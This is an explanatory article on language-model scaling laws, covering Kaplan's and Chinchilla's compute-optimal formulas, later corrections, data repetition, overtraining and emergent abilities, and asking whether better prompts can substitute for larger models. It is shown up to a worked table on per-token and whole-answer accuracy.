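# Scaling laws for language models, and whether better prompts can replace scale

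## What scale and prompts are, and what it would mean to swap them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a question, a conversation or the beginning of a document, computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds a piece, and repeats. Since about 2020, developers have improved these programs largely by scaling them up, using larger models, more training text and more computation. The improvement follows regular curves, and researchers call the formulas they fit to those curves scaling laws. Anyone using a finished model can also get better answers by changing the prompt, the text that goes in. A prompt takes minutes to write, while a new model takes months to train, so it would be useful to know whether better prompts can replace scale.

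### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list, often words or parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Their 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities by combining the input with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, through multiplication and addition. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the GPT-3 family, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Training sets the parameters, and they normally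 stay fixed while people use the model.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. A program that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. A model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. Loss measures only text prediction. Researchers separately measure downstream performance, which is a model's score on tasks people care about, such as doing arithmetic or fixing a bug.

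### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its parameters to lower the loss on an enormous body of general text. D is the number of tokens in that text. The resulting model continues documents well but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and to reason. This stage includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

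Post-training has become a much larger part of training. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) recounts that GPT-3 had no post-training, that the first instruction-following models used millions of tokens of it, and that current models use hundreds of billions, as much data as GPT-3's entire pre-training. The paper argues that developers now train models on the same kinds of task they test them on. As evidence, it reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on only worked mathematics solutions, with no pre-training, scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. "Scale" therefore now includes post-training as well as pre-training on web text. The effect of a plain prompt has changed too, since a recent model may have learned in post-training to do things that a GPT-3 user had to ask for.

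### What training and running cost

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Kaplan and colleagues derived two rules of thumb that the field still uses. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2N FLOP per token, whether it is reading the token or writing it. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and over the whole training text:

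training compute ≈ 6ND

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training a model of any size therefore takes about as much compute as running it on 3D tokens. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, training takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, as much as running it on 600 billion tokens. An exchange of 500 tokens, including both prompt and answer, takes about 10¹³ FLOP.

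Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so N in these rules counts only the parameters in use. Reinforcement learning takes more compute than ordinary training because the model must first write the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates this compute at about 8N per written token in the simplest case, with 2N for writing and 6N for learning.

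The 2N rule is also less accurate for long prompts, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra work equals the 2N term when the text is about twelve times as long, in tokens, as the model is wide (the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). That happens near 147,000 tokens for the largest GPT-3 and near 9,200 for the smallest. A small model with a very long prompt therefore saves less computation than its parameter count suggests.

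### Ways of changing a prompt

A prompt intervention is any change to the text given to a model that leaves its parameters unchanged. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, write the model's output as f(x; θ, p), where x is the problem, θ the parameters and p the prompt. In this notation, a prompt intervention changes only p, while scaling replaces θ.

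The simplest kind of better prompt is a clearer instruction. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for "a table of world records for the 200m dash", which would puzzle a person too, because it doesn't specify what the table should contain or how it should look. A clearer prompt would name the columns and say whether to include both men's and women's records.

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in front of the problem. To translate a word, the user writes several English words with their French equivalents, then the new English word alone, and the model continues the pattern. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once.

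A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the best-known example, in which the model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved example that gave only the final number, the model answered 27. When the solved example also showed its arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got it right. Users later found that just asking the model to think step by step often has a similar effect.

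In prompt optimisation, a program tries many wordings of a prompt on training examples and keeps the one that scores best. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, had a language model propose instructions, scored each on a set of problems, showed the model its earlier proposals with their scores, and asked for better ones. For Google's PaLM 2-L on school mathematics problems, the best instruction was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. The same model scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. A longer sentence that a language model had produced in an earlier automatic search also asked for step-by-step work but scored only 58.8%, so the exact wording mattered in ways that are hard to predict from its meaning.

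Optimised prompts have since grown much longer. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) started with a one-line instruction to turn a question and a summary into a search query. Its optimiser expanded that line into a detailed guide, describing which documents the first search tends to miss and giving worked examples of how to find them.

All of these take some extra computation. Solved examples add text for the model to process on every call, a chain of thought adds text for it to generate, and an optimiser has to run the model many times before anyone uses the result.

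### Where a prompt ends and a harness begins

Much of what people loosely call prompting now happens inside a larger program that decides what the model sees, runs its code, stores its notes and calls it again. This program is usually called a harness or scaffold, but definitions vary. *Harness Engineering* (2026) counts everything except the model as harness. By that definition even a text box qualifies, and *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) does call a bare prompt and response a "trivial harness". Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, uses a stricter definition that excludes systems that answer once and stop. A harness must run a loop in which each step depends on the result of the last, give the model tools that change something outside it, choose what enters the model's context, and impose at least one control that works without relying on the model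 to comply.

A prompt is the text that goes into a model call, and a harness is a program that calls a model many times and keeps state between the calls. Agrawal and colleagues make the same division in their notation, with separate symbols for the prompts, the parameters and the "control flow" that decides which call comes next. Asking for a chain of thought is then a prompt intervention, however long the answer is. Asking the same question forty times and taking the most common answer needs a harness, though a very simple one, because a program must collect the answers. Macedo would not count this as a harness, because nothing outside the model changes. For a comparison with scale, the number of calls is the most useful basis for the distinction, because a harness can multiply the computation a query uses without changing the wording, and a gain that comes from forty calls is little evidence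 about prompts.

### The question

Lesort and colleagues suggest that prompt optimisation may offer an alternative to paying for a more expensive model. The question is whether a small model with a good prompt performs as well as a larger model with a plain one, on which tasks, and at what cost.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, ran almost this comparison. Their task was a chess puzzle in which N queens must stand on an N-by-N board without attacking one another. The model saw a board with all but one queen in place and had to name the column for the last. The plain prompt just asked for it. The structured prompt listed the rules, prescribed a check of each candidate column, fixed the answer format and included worked examples. Two of the seven models they tested show the pattern:

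| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 24.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion parameters) | 57.8% | 96.4% |

The small model with the good prompt beat the large model with the plain one by 26 percentage points, but it did not beat the large model with the same good prompt. Anyone who can afford the large model can use that prompt too, so a fair comparison has to include the large model with the good prompt (the bottom right-hand cell), which the original question leaves out.

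The task also makes the prompt look better than it is. Since no two queens may share a column, the right answer is always the one column still empty, and a model that follows a checking procedure is very unlikely to miss it. A result like this shows that a prompt can supply a missing procedure when the procedure is short, but it is little evidence about tasks that need wide knowledge or a long search. The two models also differ in more than size, because they come from different developers with different training.

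It is even less clear whether the swap saves time or compute. Across the seven models, the structured prompt raised the average response time from 331 to 518 milliseconds, a factor of 1.56. But GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture of experts that uses only about 5 billion parameters on each token, fewer than Qwen3-8B does, so by the 2N rule the larger model needs less compute per token.

### Three meanings of "fixed compute"

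To compare prompts and scale fairly, researchers often hold compute fixed. "Fixed compute" can mean three things, and whether a better prompt outperforms a larger model may depend on which is meant.

**Fixed training compute** means that both models use the same amount of training compute, 6ND. A model with 5 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens uses as much as one with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, though their losses will generally differ because some ways of dividing compute between size and data work better than others. Run-time compute is not counted, even if a prompt makes the model write ten pages of reasoning, so this comparison favors prompts as much as possible.

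**Fixed compute per query** excludes training and gives each model the same compute to answer a query, calculated as 2N times the number of tokens read and written, where N is the number of parameters. If both models use all their parameters on every token, a model with 8 billion parameters can process fifteen times as many tokens as one with 120 billion. The smaller model can use the extra tokens for examples, reasoning or both. The larger model's performance also depends on its prompt, so a strict comparison gives each model the best prompt that fits within the compute limit.

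**Fixed total compute** adds everything together: training, any search for a good prompt, and all the queries the model will ever answer. With Q queries of t tokens each, the sum is roughly

6ND + search + 2NtQ

and the verdict depends on Q. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* stresses that inference, the running of a trained model, is a variable cost, which more users do not dilute as they dilute the cost of training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, draw the practical consequence. Someone who wants to show once that a model can do a thing need hardly care about run-time cost, while a company that serves the model at large scale must.

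### Three views

The first view is that a better prompt can make a smaller model perform as well as a bigger one. The second is that scale determines the limit of a model's abilities and prompts only bring out abilities it already has, which researchers call elicitation. The third is that prompts help mainly by making the model use more compute at run time, so much of the gain comes from the extra computation rather than from better wording.

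The disagreement between the first two views dates from the start of few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues deliberately used terms that left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised patterns from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition and treats examples in a prompt as a way to "activate the knowledge learned in pre-training", because no parameters change. The lack of parameter changes doesn't settle the question alone, because a model with fixed parameters can still compute something new from new input. The third view starts from cost. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a chain of thought makes a query about ten times as expensive to run, and that few-shot examples multiply the cost by between five and fifty.

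## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

A developer can lower a model's loss by adding parameters or by training on more text, and both require more compute. Scaling laws describe how much each one lowers loss, so developers use them to divide a compute budget between the two. The two best-known studies conflict on how to divide it, and developers who followed the earlier one built models that were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

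### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all language models, on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. Their smallest model had 768 parameters and their largest 1.5 billion, and their smallest dataset held 22 million tokens. When neither the text nor the training time held a model back, its loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

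This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor has the same proportional effect on the loss at any starting size. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a 5% cut, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from 500 million to a billion. The exponent for data was 0.095, so doubling the text cut the loss by about 6%. For compute, split optimally between model size and data, the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%. At a fixed size, the shape of the network hardly mattered, and varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

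Kaplan and colleagues found that, for the best use of training compute C, model size N should grow as C^0.73 and training data D as C^0.27. Someone with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since data lowers the loss faster than size does. The explanation is in Kaplan and colleagues' fit to their training curves, where the loss is the sum of two terms. One falls with model size, with an exponent of about 0.08, and the other falls with the number of training steps, with an exponent of 0.76. A fairly short run removes most of the second term, and a larger model is then a better use of compute than a longer run. They advised training very large models and stopping while the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually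 reach.

The largest models of the next two years fit that advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their power laws could not all hold forever. The laws predict a loss that falls towards zero, but real text is never perfectly predictable. And if data grew as slowly as they advised, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two curves crossed near 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, at a loss of about 1.7, though Kaplan and colleagues thought the parameter and token counts could be off by a factor of ten either way.

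### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question with larger models. They trained more than 400, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute by three methods:

- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss.
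- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and spent each one on models of many sizes. Plotted against size, the losses for each budget formed a valley, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text. The bottom of the valley gave the best size.
- **A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation for the loss, in terms of N and D, to the final losses of all the runs.

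| Estimate | N grows as | D grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

The difference grows with the compute budget. With a hundred times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues' exponents give a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text. With exponents of 0.5, model size and text both grow tenfold, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, near 20 in Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates.

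### The formula and the best split

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has become the standard form of a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many words could reasonably come next in most sentences. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

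Finding the best split is a short exercise in calculus. Since C = 6ND, a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting that into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A/N^a + B·(6N/C)^b

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

At that point, a model 1% larger would gain as much from its extra parameters as it would lose from having 1% less text. Solving for N and D gives

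N = G·(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

If a and b are equal, both exponents are one half, and size and data should grow at the same rate. The exponent for N increases with b, the exponent of the data term, because when more text reduces that term quickly, a developer needs less additional text and can put more of each budget increase into size.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

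To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with roughly the compute that had gone into Gopher. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. The published constants give these predictions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
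| Training compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term, A/N^a | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B/D^b | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was already so large that cutting its size by three quarters adds only 0.031 to the loss, while the extra text removes 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 means Chinchilla should give the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. Chinchilla also used 17% more compute by the 6ND rule, but that explains little of the improvement. If Gopher had been trained on more text with the same extra compute, its predicted loss would still have been 1.98.

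Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, although the relationship between loss and such scores is less regular than the trend in loss itself. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which lowers loss on its own, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only one pair of large models.

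### Correcting the constants

With the published constants, the fitted formula implied a model of about 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, well below the 70 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the mismatch to errors in the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 of the runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot.

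One error was rounding the fitted value of b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants. Hoffmann's team confirmed that this happened because they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Early stopping also explained why their margins of error were so narrow. They had put the exponent for N between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take around 600,000 training runs.

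The refit gave

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With these constants, N should grow as C^0.51, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the original fit. For Chinchilla's compute, the best model has about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens, which is almost exactly what Hoffmann and colleagues built. The refit therefore supports their advice, but it halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher, with predicted losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher.

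The refit also implies that when a developer splits compute C optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above E falls as C^(−0.178). Increasing compute tenfold cuts that part by about a third, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the rate was still high when they measured the loss partway through, and the loss was higher than a shorter run with a completed schedule would have reached.

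Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by repeating the 2020 study and changing one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for N moved as follows:

| Change, added to those above unless noted | N grows as |
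|---|---|
| The 2020 method, reproduced | C^0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | C^0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | C^0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | C^0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate, batch size and optimiser for each model size, with no learning-rate decay | C^0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and by about 90% for the smallest, which changes the slope of the curve. The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training run for some of their small models. Those models had to train on extra text to get past it, so small models seemed to need a lot of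 data and larger ones only slightly more. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the problem, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Kaplan and colleagues' raw runs gave an exponent of 0.88, which they reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a simpler explanation for the corrected figure. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, the tables that link each token in the vocabulary to a list of numbers. These are a tiny share of a large model's parameters but can be half the total in a model with about 20 million. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the 2020 study's size range, and counted parameters as that study had. This gave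 an exponent of 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

In both explanations, the error comes from small models. The output layer, the embeddings and a fixed warm-up all matter less as models grow, so Kaplan and colleagues' mistakes were largest for their smallest models. Those models skewed the slope of the line that the team then extended to GPT-3 and beyond.

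### Scaling laws in very small models

After this episode, many researchers came to distrust scaling laws derived from models below about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem was the models' hyperparameters, not their size. Hyperparameters are settings, such as learning rate and batch size, that a developer fixes before training.

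They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 randomly chosen settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. One run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million.

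Unlike Pearce and Song, Lourie and colleagues found that it made little difference which parameters they counted. The two results are compatible because Lourie and colleagues judged how well each law fitted and predicted losses, while Pearce and Song looked at the split of compute each law implied. Similarly, lowering the learning rate during training barely changed the best split in Porian and colleagues' runs, but it cut Lourie and colleagues' prediction error by 98%.

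Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far from its data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate random samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, because the samples gave very different estimates of E, the loss floor. A small model's loss is far above E, so small random differences between runs can change the estimate greatly.

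The choice of E can change which model design looks better at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging a transformer's layers, and one had the lower loss at every size they trained. When they let E differ between the arrangements, the extended curves eventually crossed, and the other arrangement had the lower predicted loss from there on. The curves never crossed when both arrangements shared the same E.

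The choice of formula also affects extrapolation. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of more text does not depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that links the two, as the formula from Kaplan and colleagues did. On one large set of training runs, this link cut prediction error by about two thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training. The error hardly changed for the most distant predictions.

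### When the text runs out

If data must grow as fast as model size, large models need enormous amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially. Developers therefore train on the same text more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch.

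The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new, so it does not cover repeated data. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023. According to the summary of their results in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), repeating data for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text, useful gains continue to about 16 epochs, and by 40 they have ended. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) supports the first finding, since loss in its experiments was still falling after four epochs even when the model had only 12.5 unique tokens per parameter. With four epochs, a developer has four times as many tokens to train on and can also make the model four times as large, which together takes 16 times the compute.

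Beyond that, repetition can do harm. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes loss falling for several epochs and then rising because the model overfits, learning details of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues had found that overfitting gets worse as a model grows relative to its data, so the value of another pass depends on the model's size. The Chinchilla formula cannot represent this dependence because it adds separate terms for size and data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that a formula linking the two fits training runs with repeated data much better.

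They also tried randomly masking parts of the text during training to get more from it. By their formula, this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Methods like this can stretch a limited supply, but the gain is small compared with the tenfold increase in text that a hundredfold increase in compute requires.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

Hoffmann and colleagues' rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It leaves out the cost of running the model after training, which is lower for smaller models. Developers who expect many users therefore choose a smaller model and train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining.

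The refitted formula implies that matching Chinchilla's loss with half its parameters, 35 billion, would take about 3.6 trillion tokens and 30% more training compute. The smaller model would need half as much compute for each token it later read or wrote, so it would use less compute overall once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. Matching the loss with a quarter of the parameters would take about 29 trillion tokens and five times Chinchilla's training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the formula's size term alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire loss above E. These figures extrapolate well beyond the runs used to fit the formula, and they assume the training methods of 2022.

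Developers now overtrain heavily, using far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio of 20. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) cites Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained on 8 trillion (about 890). *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives a more extreme case, the smallest Qwen2 model, which has half a billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. That is 24,000 tokens per parameter, or 1,200 times the Chinchilla ratio.

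*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* surveyed 257 base models, meaning models before post-training, and found these medians:

| Kind of model | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture of experts (counting only the parameters in use) | 1,640 |

The first three rows are for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. In those rows, smaller models are trained on much more text per parameter, which narrows the gap in training compute between small and large models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would take 77 times the training compute of an 8-billion-parameter one. At the medians in the table, it takes about 15 times as much. When a small current model with a good prompt comes close to a large one, it may be partly because the small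 model has had so much training for its size.

### Loss and the length of the context

A prompt changes neither N nor D, so it doesn't change the loss the formula predicts. But that loss is an average over every position in a text, and some positions are much easier to predict than others. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position in passages of 1,024 tokens and found that it fell as a power law with the number of preceding tokens. By the end of a passage, the model can use the topic, names and style of the earlier text to predict what comes next.

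Part of this would hold for any good predictor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that seeing more of the preceding text can never, on average, make the next token more uncertain. How much a model benefits also depends on the model. Larger models had lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no context to use, and their loss fell faster over the early tokens. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) points out that where the loss stops falling, either the earlier text holds nothing more of use or the model cannot use it. A prompt is also earlier text, so it can lower the loss on the tokens that follow if it contains something relevant that the model can use.

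## How lower loss turns into better task performance

The formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann predict loss, but people compare prompts by counting right answers. Anyone who claims that a prompt equals the effect of some amount of scale has to connect loss to right answers. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 50%. If this equals the effect of tripling the training compute, a similar model with three times the compute should also score 50% with the old prompt. Usually nobody has trained that model, so the claim depends on a curve that relates compute to score. A ten-point gain may correspond to slightly more compute where the curve is steep, or to a hundred times as much where it is nearly flat. If scores rise and fall irregularly as models grow, the gain doesn't correspond to any single amount of compute.

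### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

The usual way to get such a curve has two steps. Researchers predict a model's loss from its training compute, and then predict its task score from its loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this on 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three collections of web text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, and between 5 and 640 training tokens per parameter. To predict loss, they rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute and tokens per parameter. To get from loss to task performance, they fitted

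Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Err is the share of wrong answers, averaged over a set of tasks, L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. When the loss is high, the exponential term is close to zero and the error rate stays near ε. As the loss falls, each cut of the same size multiplies the gap between ε and the error rate by the same factor. A cut of 0.1 in the loss therefore lowers the error rate more for a model with low loss than for one with high loss.

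They fitted the loss formula to five small runs, none with more than 411 million parameters, and the error formula to the same runs plus one model of 1.4 billion. They then predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as all those runs together. The table gives the gap between the predicted and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual one:

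| Task | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |

The average is far easier to predict than any one task, probably because the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel out. But its prediction error rose from 0.05% to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They had also picked the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by ten points, and they tested only models without post-training. Most claims about prompts concern a single benchmark and a post-trained model, where the two-step method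 has much less support.

### Sudden jumps

On some tasks, the curve seemed to have a cliff in it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. They counted prompting methods too, if a method did nothing or did harm below some size. These are some of the points at which they found the rise:

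| Ability or method | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |
| Chain of thought on mathematics word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA, 68 billion |
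| Chain of thought without solved examples | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |

Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds were not fixed, since better data or training could lower them. Extrapolation can also go badly wrong, as the word-meaning task shows. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt contained one example. Brown's team suggested that the network's design might be the cause and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance on the task with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

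If jumps like these were common and unpredictable, it would make little sense to measure a prompt's benefit in compute. A prompt that triggered a jump in one model would look enormously useful there but useless on a slightly smaller model.

### A smooth improvement that looks like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps in task performance came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n tokens right with probability pⁿ. For a long answer, this stays close to zero until p is close to 1.

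In a hypothetical example, an answer is ten tokens long, and every tenfold increase in training compute halves the model's loss per token. The model gets one token right with probability exp(−loss) and all ten right with probability exp(−10 × loss).

| Training compute | Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
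| 10× | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100× | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000× | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000× | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 100,000× | 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 0.2 |

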